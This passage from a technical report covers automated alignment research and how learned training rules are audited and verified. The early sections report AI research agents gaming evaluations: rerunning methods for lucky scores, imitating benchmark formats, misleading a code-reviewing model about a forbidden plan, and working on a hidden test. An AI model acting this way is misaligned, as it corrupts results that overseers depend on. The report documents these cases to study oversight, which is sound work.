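Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. For each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%.

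The comparison favored the agents, who could revise their methods after every result, while the human researchers submitted a written idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflates it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, though revision might have fixed that.

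Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine them. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents didn't need help with ideas for these problems, but people had already defined the failures and built the benchmarks, which was difficult work.

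The researchers also tried the approach on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 could change only the data, not the learning rule. The score also came from the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on, with no independent test like the one in the main study.

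### Papers frozen before the results

A search that produces 1,601 methods is too large for people to check by rerunning everything. Chen and colleagues therefore made the agents document each method before testing it:

1. The agent writes a short paper that explains the problem, the training loss, the data, the settings and why the method should work. It must cite at least five earlier works and cannot include results.
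2. One reviewing model reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or answers from a larger model.
3. A second reviewing model compares the code with the paper. It rejects the method if the two differ in any important way, or if the paper leaves out something that a reader would need to repeat the work.
4. The system freezes the paper and approves that exact version of the code. Any edit requires a new approval.
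5. The method trains the model, and a separate program scores it. The unchanged paper then appears with the result.

Freezing the paper prevents an agent from inventing an explanation to fit the result, and comparing it with the code makes it harder for the agent to describe one method and run another. People can therefore find out what an agent did and what it expected, but they still can't be sure the method worked for the stated reason. With about 150 frozen papers per failure, one paper's method could win by luck, and its explanation would look like a successful prediction.

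After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to score higher by chance, as agents also did in InnovationEval. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewing model about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked.

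The true number could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. The code reviewer was also based on Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so it could share their blind spots.

In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to restore safe behavior in a model altered to stop refusing requests. The agent could test its attempts on 338 questions as often as it liked, but it used another 337 only once, after committing to its final choice, so it couldn't raise its score on those by rerunning a method until it got a lucky result.

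### Gaming that people miss

Human supervision doesn't solve the problem by itself. In one automated project, agents had to teach a model groups of artificial concepts, and the researcher thought that all the agents had done valuable work. But questioning individual agents during the run revealed that one had submitted more than ten near-copies in a row to benefit from noise in the score, and another had stopped using the public test and was working directly on the hidden one. The researcher had no reason to suspect this from the score, which had risen steadily throughout.

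In a second project, the agents' task was to gather evidence for a blog post, with language models as judges. The agents soon discovered that identical text could get very different scores, and they kept resubmitting it. When people told them to try something new, they made a few changes and then went back to resubmitting. In a third project, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests and produced a useful result, perhaps because they could no longer raise their score.

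Open-ended work may generally be more prone to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found it about ten times as often on open-ended research tasks as on narrow programming tasks, even though nobody had asked the agents to cheat.

There is some evidence that an outer loop can also make agents more honest. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search in which agents rewrote the software that guides their own work. The rate of reward hacking on new programming tasks fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for a human-designed agent. The search's designers did not measure reward hacking during the search, but they kept the score that agents could see separate from the one used to select them. The test had only 38 cases, so the last agent hacked in only about three fewer cases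 than the human-designed one.

### Failures without a benchmark

Both Anthropic studies used problems that software could score. Much of alignment research cannot be scored this way, so a person or another model has to judge whether an argument or a safety assessment is sound. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives several reasons to expect more undetected errors when agents do this work. The agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, their arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate, and agents with the same weights may all make the same mistake.

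Selection makes this worse, because an outer loop that rewards approval will favor methods with the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose agents produce 100 errors of each of two kinds, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Reviewers will then miss 10 errors of the first kind and 90 of the second.

In most fields, later experiments or failures in use expose such errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment can't safely rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

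Even when a failure can be measured, it can be hard to search for training methods that fix it. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and others may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each method needed only half an hour of training. If every trial took days, alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

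## Auditing a discovered rule

An auditor wants to know what a learning rule computes, when it behaves differently from familiar rules such as Adam, and why it works. Running the rule on chosen inputs can answer the first two questions. Explaining why it works requires an argument, which a search that selects rules by their scores doesn't provide.

### Treating an optimizer as a dynamical system

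Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, analyzed the inner workings of recurrent networks similar to the 2016 LSTM optimizer. They meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks, from linear regression to a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. Each learned optimizer achieved a lower average training loss than Adam and two other hand-designed methods, even though the researchers had picked each hand-designed method's settings from 2,500 random samples.

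These optimizers receive only the gradient g of one weight θ and keep a list of numbers h, called the state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), g(t))

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + w·h(t+1)

Meta-training determines the function F and the readout weights w. To see what an optimizer does in a given state, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the state h fixed, varied the gradient g and plotted the resulting change in the parameter θ. Gradient descent gives a straight line with slope −η, where η is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and a method that adapts its step size changes the slope. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the ends.

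The learned optimizers' curves were straight in the middle and flat at the ends, so meta-training had found a soft form of clipping. The amount of clipping depended on the task. In linear regression, gradients mostly stayed in the straight part, while on a test function with a steep, curved valley, a small but meaningful share reached the flat ends.

To understand how the state changes over time, the researchers looked for fixed points, states that F leaves unchanged as long as the gradient stays the same. Close to a fixed point F is almost linear, and the state separates into independent parts that each follow

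v(t+1) = βv(t) + αg(t) + constant

This is momentum, and each part has its own β. If β = 0.9, a gradient still has 35% of its original influence after ten steps. In some of the optimizers, the main β exactly matched the best value for hand-tuned momentum.

Two of the optimizers had also learned a step-size schedule. Their states began away from the fixed point and drifted toward it even when every gradient was zero. The drift didn't move θ, but it changed the slope of the curve and therefore the size of later steps. All four optimizers took smaller steps after large gradients. Adam does this by averaging squared gradients, but in these optimizers large gradients moved the state toward shallower parts of the curve.

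The evidence is weaker for one other behavior, the digit optimizer's use of larger steps in later layers. The optimizer had no input that identified the layer. It may have relied on differences in gradient size, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation. They also had no overall account of how the mechanisms work together. They suggested building a simpler optimizer from the mechanisms, which would test whether they had missed anything important.

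The plots work well because these optimizers have a single input. A standard MLP optimizer has 39 inputs, and testing every combination of ten values for each would take 10³⁹ trials, so an auditor of a current design has to choose which inputs to test.

### Turning a network into a formula

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, tried to replace whole optimizers with formulas. They recorded a learned optimizer's inputs and outputs during training, then ran an evolutionary search for a formula that gave the same outputs. For the 2016 LSTM design, one result was

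Δθ = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh t) × [erfc(sinh g(t) + Σ cᵢ tanh g(t−i)) − 1]

The first factor is a step size that shrinks over time. The sum acts as momentum over the latest 20 gradients, each clipped by tanh. Because erfc always lies between 0 and 2, the bracket lies between −1 and 1. An auditor can therefore see that no update exceeds 0.013. If t counts steps, this limit falls to about 0.001 by step 10.

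That limit applies to the formula, but the LSTM could still take a larger step on an input where the two disagree, which they often did. Zheng and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the optimizer's updates that the formula accounts for. R² was 0.46 on one problem and 0.54 on another for this LSTM, and 0.93 or 0.94 for LSTMs whose inputs had already gone through calculations like Adam's.

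A poor fit doesn't necessarily mean that a rule is complicated, because the search can miss a simple one. When Zheng and colleagues tested their method on known rules, it recovered gradient descent exactly. With Adam, which takes only a few lines to write down, R² was 0.89 on gradients from a large image network but only 0.25 and 0.31 on the two problems above.

They also trained networks with the formulas to see how much performance was lost:

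| Learned optimizer | Complexity score of its formula | Loss with the original | Loss with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with raw gradients and improved meta-training | 220.6 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| LSTM with Adam-style inputs | 104.7 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Smaller LSTM with more varied inputs | 67.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The most complicated optimizer lost the most, although results varied so much that even this gap is uncertain. The last formula is a weighted sum of clipped features. It is simple partly because the complexity is in the features, each of which is calculated from past gradients.

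More complex formulas didn't always perform better. A formula with a complexity of 100 trained an image classifier to 95.4% accuracy, while one with a complexity of 200 reached only 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

Zheng and colleagues tuned the formula's coefficients on the new task before the test that gave 95.4%, so the formula no longer described the original LSTM. But it did slightly better than the best hand-tuned version of gradient descent in their comparison (95.31%). Someone who wants an auditable optimizer could use such a formula and discard the network, and then it would no longer matter whether the two agree. This won't work for every rule, since Goldie and colleagues found that fitted formulas failed badly for an optimizer with many inputs.

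### Lion was readable before anyone could explain it

Lion needs no distillation because it is already a short formula. Its discoverers tested it widely without knowing what problem it solves. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2023) showed that Lion minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay setting.

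The limit follows from a short calculation. Lion's update is

θ(t) = (1 − ηλ) θ(t−1) − η sign(c(t))

The last term can move the weight by at most η, so when ηλ is between 0 and 1,

|θ(t)| − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ) (|θ(t−1)| − 1/λ)

A weight within the limit therefore stays there, and a weight outside it moves closer to it at every step. With λ = 10 and η = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 and the factor is 0.9. A weight that starts at 0.5 exceeds the limit by 0.4. The excess is at most 0.36 after one step and 0.05 after 20. When Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps.

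The limit can change the solution. One of their examples is the loss (x − 1.5)² + y², which is lowest at (1.5, 0). With λ = 0.5, the limit is 2 and Lion can reach that point. With λ = 1.5, the limit is 0.67, so the best permitted point is (0.67, 0), where the loss is 0.69. A user who didn't know about the limit might see the loss stop at 0.69 and try to fix it by changing the step size, which wouldn't help.

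It was harder to prove that Lion minimizes the loss within these limits, because momentum can make the loss rise temporarily. Chen and colleagues needed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises during training. For weights within the limits, it has the form

H = f(θ) + k Σ (|m| + λθm)

where f is the loss, m is Lion's running average of the gradient, k is a constant and the sum runs over all weights. The added terms cannot be negative, because λθ lies between −1 and 1. The proof that H never rises is for an idealized version of Lion with infinitely small steps, and the paper analyzes ordinary steps separately. The researchers found H by working backwards from known inequalities "with some guesswork". *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) automates part of this work, with a tool that converts an existing convergence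 proof into one based on a Lyapunov function.

*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies the decay only when a weight is already moving toward zero. The same kind of analysis shows that this removes the hidden limit, so Lion could reach (1.5, 0) in the example above even with λ = 1.5.

Later papers studied how fast Lion converges. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that, from a suitable starting point, Lion approaches a solution of the constrained problem at the same rate per step as stochastic gradient descent. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) proves that Lion achieves the best possible rate on unconstrained problems, but the proof requires the weight decay λ to be at most 1/(2ηT), where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. With η = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, λ could be no larger than 0.05. Lion's discoverers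 generally used much more weight decay than AdamW needs, so many practical runs probably fall outside this theorem.

An auditor can now say what problem Lion solves, but none of this fully explains why its solutions are sometimes better, as when Lion beat AdamW on vision transformers. Chen and colleagues say only that the limit may help a model generalize.

Other readable rules are less well understood. Perin and colleagues also found a local rule for a small network that compresses and reconstructs images. The rule reached a loss of 1.90, compared with 1.27 for backpropagation and 3.35 when the first layer stayed at its random starting weights. They printed the eight largest terms for the second layer and recognized terms that reward accurate reconstruction, but no single term dominates, since the eight coefficients range only from 2.45 to 4.30 in size.

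### Finding the rule inside a language model

A language model that learns from its prompt has no separate learning rule to print or distill. Probes like those of Akyürek and colleagues can read quantities from the model's activations but can't show that the model uses them. Circuit analysis tests whether the model uses them by changing the activations and measuring how the answer changes.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied it to three language models with three to four billion weights. Each prompt contained up to twelve sentences with invented labels, such as *bar* for complaints and *foo* for pleasant experiences, followed by a new sentence to label. They scored each model by its margin, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the right label to the probability it gave the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the right label was about seven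 times more likely.

In one experiment on Qwen3-4B, researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, ran the model on both, and copied selected activations from one run into the other. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the attention values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the change in the margin. When they replaced a sentence with one of the opposite type, the margin fell by 2.87, and the attention keys at those tokens accounted for 2.35 of that drop. Each label token therefore stores the label in its attention value and the type of the preceding sentence in its attention key.

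About 90 attention heads compare the new sentence's type with these keys and collect the matching labels. Another signal strengthens this lookup when a label has appeared more than once, and about two dozen heads push against the most recent label. The rule looks more like a lookup than the gradient steps that small transformers learn for regression.

This is a detailed explanation, but the rule can't simply be cut out of the model:

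- **Many heads share the work.** Disabling 20 of the heads that collect labels lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09.
- **The rest of the model still matters.** Gao and Gao kept 79 heads and replaced the output of all the others at the last token. About 60% of the margin survived, but this test left the whole model running at every earlier token, where it builds the keys.
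- **A larger extract behaves differently.** With 189 heads, the margin was higher than in the complete model, because some of the removed heads normally hold the answer back.
- **Word meanings interfere.** With labels such as *animal* and *food*, only about half of the margin came from the examples. The rest came from what the words mean, mostly through other parts of the model.

The explanation is also accurate only over a limited range of prompt lengths. Gao and Gao wrote a formula for how much attention each head pays to matching labels and fitted it to prompts with twelve examples. For Qwen, the median error was 0.07 on prompts with one example per label but 0.15 on prompts with eighteen examples. On the eighteen-example prompts, the formula predicted too much attention for more than 90% of the heads in Qwen and Llama. An auditor who tested only short prompts would therefore overestimate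 the formula's accuracy on longer ones.

How trained transformers solve even simple regression isn't settled. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes least squares, but describes its trained transformer as "not fully explained".

An auditor can still learn more by looking inside a model than from its predictions alone. In *PatternMiner* (2026), two AI agents each tried to write a mathematical rule for the problem a small model had learned. The agent that saw only the model's predictions wrote a rule that worked on 174 of 249 new pairs of examples. The other agent also saw how swapping the outputs of attention heads changed the predictions, and its rule worked on 214. This was a single comparison on a pure mathematics problem, so it is only suggestive for learning rules.

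### An independent audit of Disco103

The team that discovered DiscoRL examined what an earlier rule's predictions represent, such as large upcoming rewards. Luo tested what the released rule, Disco103, does with the memory it keeps throughout an agent's training.

Luo first reset the memory to zero after every update. On the game Catch, Disco103 normally works even when rewards are a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. With the memory reset, it worked only when rewards were the usual size or larger. The memory therefore helps the rule handle small rewards.

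Luo also gave new agents a memory from an earlier run. These are the scores with very small rewards, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect:

| Source of the memory | Memory could change | Luo restored it after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Run with equally small rewards | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Run with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

An unsuitable memory did much more damage when the rule couldn't revise it. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse a rule's memory from one training run in another.

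These are good causal tests, but the memory's role depends on the task. In a simplified version of Breakout, erasing it didn't narrow the range of usable rewards. The tests also don't identify which of the memory's numbers encode the size of the rewards or how the rule uses them to set an agent's targets.

### What each kind of rule allows

| Kind of rule | What people can read | What they can test | What stays opaque |
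|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | Its inputs, weights and meta-training tasks | Its response to chosen gradients, and how well a formula imitates it | How its mechanisms combine, especially on unusual inputs |
| Program or formula | Every operation | The effect of removing a term, and theorems about the formula | Why its solutions generalize better or worse |
| Disco103 | Its weights and the form of its targets | The effect of erasing, freezing or replacing its memory | What the memory encodes and how it affects the targets |
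| In-context learner | The prompt and the model's weights | The effect of swapping activations or disabling heads | Where the rule ends and the rest of the model begins |

### Nobody fully understands Adam either

Developers have trained large models with Adam for years without an explanation of how it works, so it may seem unfair to require one for discovered rules. Adam's original convergence proof was wrong, and nobody can say in general which of many possible solutions the optimizer will reach. Muon, another hand-designed optimizer, was also showing promising results before *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, by Chen, Li and Liu, extended the theory of Lion, a discovered rule, to it. That theory helped explain Muon by showing that, when used with weight decay, it limits how strongly each weight matrix can stretch its input.

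This is a good argument against requiring a complete explanation before anyone uses a rule, but a much weaker one for skipping the audit. Adam's formula is short, and its designers had a reason for each term that didn't depend on benchmark scores. People have also learned many of the ways it fails over more than ten years of use.

Lion is now in nearly the same position as Adam, with a readable formula, a theory and several years of use. Disco103 has good results but none of Adam's other advantages. Experience could eventually make up for some of what it lacks, but only for that one rule, and a search can produce new rules much faster than people can gain experience with them.

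### What providers must document

Understanding a training method also matters legally. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request, with an exemption for some open models. Annex XI lists what the documentation covers, including the training methods and techniques, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is designed to optimize for.

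A provider that trained with Lion could give the formula, describe the search that found it and explain the limit on the weights. A provider that used Celo2 could describe the small network, the four image tasks and the average loss that meta-training minimized. Either provider would justify its choice mostly by the rule's good test results. VeLO would be harder to document, because its meta-training had no single well-defined objective and its developers intervened by hand throughout.

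For methods written by AI agents, a paper frozen before the results were known could supply a rationale, but not evidence that the rationale is correct. If an agent rewrites the optimizer during training, as in OPAL, the provider would have to save every version of the code. In-context learning fits the list least well because no one chose the rule, so the provider can describe the pretraining that produced it but has no design choice to justify.

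Annex XI requires providers to document the reasons behind a choice. A provider could apparently meet this requirement by truthfully stating that its learning rule scored best, without knowing why the rule works or what tendencies it gives to the models it trains.

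## Verifying a rule before it is used

When an audit leaves a rule partly unexplained, as with Disco103, developers may still want some assurance before they use the rule to train a large model. The strongest assurance is a proof that covers every problem in a class and training runs of any length. Weaker methods cover a fixed number of steps, most problems of one kind, or only the runs that someone has tried. Such a proof also needs the strictest assumptions about the loss, and large neural networks rarely meet them.

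### Rules that have to converge

One way to guarantee convergence is to let the outer loop choose only among rules that converge, as Lu and colleagues did in reinforcement learning when they kept their search inside Mirror Learning. Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, do this for optimizers. Their rule adds a learned term v to gradient descent:

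θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t) + v(t)

The loss f must have a lower bound, and its gradient must change at most β times as fast as the weights do, but f does not have to be convex. If η is between 0 and 1/β and the squared sizes of the learned terms have a finite sum, the gradient goes to zero.

The proof rests on one inequality. A gradient step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared gradient, and the learned term can raise it only in proportion to its own squared size. With two positive constants c and C,

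c |g(t)|² ≤ f(θ(t)) − f(θ(t+1)) + C |v(t)|²

Summing this over all steps leaves the total decrease in the loss and the sum of the squared learned terms on the right side. Both are finite, so the sum of the squared gradients is also finite, and the gradients must shrink to zero.

The loss f(x) = 5x² has a curvature of 10, so η must be below 0.1. With η = 0.05, a gradient step halves x. If x starts at 1, a bad learned term of −1.7 moves it to −1.2 instead of 0.5. If the learned term is zero from then on, x halves at every step and is within 0.0012 of the minimum ten steps later. A constant learned term of 0.1 would make x converge to 0.2 instead of the minimum, but the condition rules this term out because the sum of its squares is infinite.

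Martin and Furieri meet the condition with two networks. One sets the direction of v and the other sets its size. The second network's structure makes its outputs shrink to zero whatever its weights are. The outer loop can therefore adjust all the weights freely, and the rule converges even if meta-training ends early.

Martin and Furieri also prove a converse. Any rule whose updates and gradients both have finite sums of squares belongs to the family, because the difference between its step and a gradient step is a permitted learned term. Limiting the search to this family therefore excludes no rule that converges at least this fast.

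For training on batches, they prove a similar result for a rule that visits the batches in a fixed order and gradually lowers its step size. They meta-trained such a rule on 50-step runs of a one-layer digit classifier and compared it with an LSTM optimizer that had no guarantee. These are the accuracies after 20 steps, in percent:

| Classifier's activation function | Guaranteed rule | LSTM | Best hand-designed optimizer |
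|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, as in meta-training | 87.0 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Sigmoid | 86.8 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| ReLU | 86.3 | 88.3 | 61.1 |

The LSTM's updates did not shrink toward zero, and the classifier's weights eventually diverged. Someone who compared the two learned rules on the ReLU classifier after 20 steps would have picked the LSTM. The other rule had the guarantee but still failed to generalize to pictures of clothing with this simple classifier. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, which a ReLU network does not have.

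### Guaranteeing a speed

A gradient that eventually goes to zero could take a very long time to get there. In *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025) extended the approach to linear convergence, in which the distance to a solution shrinks roughly in proportion to γ^t for some γ below 1. They start from a known method that multiplies the distance by at most γ at every step. If the learned term also shrinks like γ^t, the combined rule keeps the same γ, although an extra factor that grows with t can slow convergence.

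In the example above, γ is 0.5. Suppose the learned term may be as large as 0.5^t. A good learned term could be −0.5 at the first step, which would put x at the minimum. The worst one would always push x away from the minimum, leaving it at a distance of (1 + 2t) × 0.5^t after t steps. After ten steps that is 0.021, which is 21 times the distance that gradient descent alone would leave.

Some fast methods, such as Nesterov's accelerated gradient, do not get closer to the solution at every step. With these methods, the learned term can act only at intervals, and the guaranteed rate gets worse. For example, suppose a method guarantees that the distance to the solution after t steps is at most 2 × 0.9^t times the starting distance. If the learned term acts every seven steps, the theorem guarantees a rate of only 0.994 per step, compared with 0.932 if it acts every 20 steps.

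The theory covers strongly convex problems, some nonconvex ones, and problems with linear constraints. Even for these, the guarantee can be weak. For the main class of nonconvex problems, gradient descent has γ = √(1 − μ²/β²), where μ measures how strongly the gradient points away from the solutions. If β is 100 times μ, then γ is 0.99995, and the distance is guaranteed to halve only about every 14,000 steps. A learned term may do far better on typical problems, but that is an empirical result, not part of the proof.

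### Safeguards

A safeguard leaves the learned rule unchanged and checks its steps one at a time. The simplest check compares the loss before and after each step. For example, the loss f(x) = 5x² is 5 at x = 1. If a learned optimizer proposes moving to x = −1.2, where the loss is 7.2, the safeguard rejects the step. It instead takes a gradient step with learning rate 0.05, which moves x to 0.5 and lowers the loss to 1.25.

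This check is too strict for some good optimizers, because a step that raises the loss can lead to a better result later. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, therefore use a looser one. Let T(x) be the point that the fallback method would reach from x in one step. The distance |x − T(x)|, called the residual, is zero only at a solution. The safeguard accepts a proposed point y if

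|y − T(y)| ≤ αμ

where α is slightly below 1 and μ follows the residuals of earlier accepted steps, for example as a running average.

In the example, the fallback would go from 1 to 0.5, so μ starts at 0.5. From −1.2 the fallback would go to −0.6. That residual of 0.6 is above μ, so this check also rejects the bad step. If the optimizer instead proposes 0.1, the residual is 0.05 and the safeguard accepts the step. If the running average gives the newest residual a weight of 0.25, μ then falls to 0.39. The safeguard would also accept a next step from 0.1 to 0.4, because its residual is only 0.2, even though the step would raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.8.

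Heaton and colleagues prove that the guarded optimizer approaches a solution on convex problems under mild conditions. If the safeguard accepts infinitely many learned steps, μ shrinks to zero and forces the residual to zero too. Otherwise, the optimizer eventually uses only the fallback, which converges by a classical theorem.

They tested this with optimizers meta-trained to recover signals with mostly zero entries from noisy measurements. On new signals with twice as many nonzero entries and a wider range of values, the unguarded optimizer diverged. The guarded one converged, using the fallback only at steps 2, 7 and 12. On data like those in meta-training, the learned optimizers cut the computation by orders of magnitude. A safeguard can therefore keep most of a rule's speed if the rule makes only occasional mistakes.

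Neural networks are harder to protect. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) tests a safeguard on several networks, including an image classifier, but its convergence theorems assume a convex, smooth loss. When training uses batches, a step can lower the loss on one batch but raise it on the full dataset, and checking the full dataset at every step would take too much compute. A strict loss check would also reject some of gradient descent's own steps, since the loss often rises briefly even when training succeeds. A safeguard is still a sensible way to protect a large network against divergence, but no proof guarantees that it will work.

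### Computing the worst case

For some simple families of problems, software can find the worst case exactly. Ranjan, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, consider quadratic problems that share a structure but differ in some of their numbers, as when a controller repeatedly solves similar problems. They express the search for the largest possible residual after a given number of steps as a mixed-integer linear program, which existing software can solve exactly. Every operation in the method has to be linear or piecewise linear, such as replacing negative values with zero, and whole-number variables record which piece applies.

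A one-weight version can be worked by hand, though problems with many weights and many pieces need the software. Let the loss be 5x² − bx, where b is any number between −1 and 1, and let gradient descent start at zero with η = 0.05. After three steps the residual is 0.00625|b|. Since |b| is at most 1, this one calculation shows that the residual is at most 0.00625 for all of these infinitely many problems.

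Ranjan and colleagues lowered the guaranteed worst-case residual by several orders of magnitude on problems from network optimization, signal processing and control, bringing it close to the true worst case. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) concerns guarantees for learned methods, also on families of convex problems.

Computation time limits how many steps these methods can cover. Performance estimation, a related technique that calculates the worst case over a whole class of functions, took nearly an hour to cover 70 steps in Sambharya and Stellato's *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024). Exact verification is much further off for a learned optimizer that trains language models, such as Celo2. Its features involve divisions and square roots, the language model's loss is not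 quadratic, and a training run lasts many thousands of steps.

### Guarantees for most problems of one kind

To get a statistical guarantee, the developer draws N problems independently from one distribution and runs the optimizer on each. The results give a limit on how badly the optimizer does, on average, on new problems from the same distribution, but the guarantee does not cover every individual problem.

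Ordinary statistics is enough if the developer fixed the optimizer beforehand. It is not enough if the outer loop chose the optimizer for its results on those same N problems, because some of those results will be luck. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the problems, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over possible optimizer settings. The outer loop then uses the problems to choose another distribution, Q. If the loss always lies between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

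loss on new problems ≤ loss on the N problems + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/ε))/λ + λC²/(8N)

Both losses are averages over Q, and the developer picks λ in advance. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P, so the correction is larger when the outer loop has learned more from the N problems.

Suppose C = 1, N = 250, ε = 0.05, the divergence is 5 and λ is 126. The correction is then 0.13, and an average loss of 0.20 on the known problems guarantees an average of at most 0.33 on new ones. With 25,000 problems instead of 250 and a suitable λ, the correction falls to about 0.01.

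Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, derived a version of the bound that also holds when the loss has no upper limit. They warn that minimizing such a bound can select an optimizer that is very fast on a few problems and diverges on the rest, because their bound counts only the problems on which the optimizer reaches a target. They therefore included an optimizer in P only if it reached the target on an estimated 95% of problems. Q can give weight only to optimizers in P, so every optimizer it can select also meets this requirement.

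One test was to train a small neural network to fit a curve. The learned optimizer reached the loss of the true curve in about 25 steps, while Adam, with the best of 100 step sizes, did not reach it in 200. However, the bound guaranteed only that the learned optimizer would do about as well as Adam on average, a much smaller advantage than the one measured.

Sucker and colleagues acknowledge limits to their guarantee. It bounds the loss after a set number of steps but does not show that the optimizer converges. The theory also requires a fixed starting point and an optimizer without randomness, which excludes ordinary training on random batches. The bound applies to an average over Q, but in the experiments they ran the single most probable optimizer in Q. A developer who did the same would not, strictly speaking, have a guarantee for that optimizer.

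Sambharya and Stellato count failures instead of averaging losses. A run fails if it misses a chosen tolerance after a chosen number of steps. Each result is therefore 0 or 1, so they don't need to assume anything about the size of the loss. In one example, they test a hand-designed method for sharpening blurred pictures of letters. Worst-case theory guarantees a residual of 0.01 for every picture after 80,932 steps. From 1,000 sample pictures, they could guarantee that at least 30% of such pictures reach that residual within 270 steps, and 90% of the pictures in their data reached it within 285. The worst-case figure can therefore be far from typical performance.

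The two approaches also work together. Martin and colleagues point out that if a rule converges by construction, its loss has an upper limit, so the simpler PAC-Bayes bounds apply directly.

The bounds assume that problems are drawn independently from one distribution. That is reasonable for a controller or a camera that solves thousands of similar problems a day. It does not hold for a developer's next large model, which is usually bigger than the earlier ones and has new data and a changed architecture. The bounds therefore describe how well a rule works on more problems from the same distribution, but they do not solve the problem of meta-generalization.

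### How many test runs are enough?

Testing needs no theory of the optimizer at all. The developer fixes the rule, decides what counts as a failure and does n independent runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible at the 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

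The second column below uses this formula, and the third uses Sambharya and Stellato's more general bound, which comes to about 3.7/n when there are no failures:

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Limit from the general bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Showing that a rule fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

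Developers cannot do this many runs with the largest models. If one training run occupies a data center for two months, 300 runs would occupy it for 50 years. A developer who has done one successful run at full size can rule out only failure rates above 95%. In practice, confidence in a large run comes from smaller runs and from experience with similar rules.

Small runs are useful mainly for finding faults. If a rule diverges on a small model, the developer can study the problem with little compute. But 300 small runs without a failure only limit the failure rate for small runs. Both VeLO and Celo2 with ELO did well on small models but less well on larger ones. Some instabilities also become noticeable only in long runs. Running the same rule at several sizes and lengths helps, because a steadily shrinking margin is a warning. Extrapolating the trend still assumes that no new effect appears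 at the next size.

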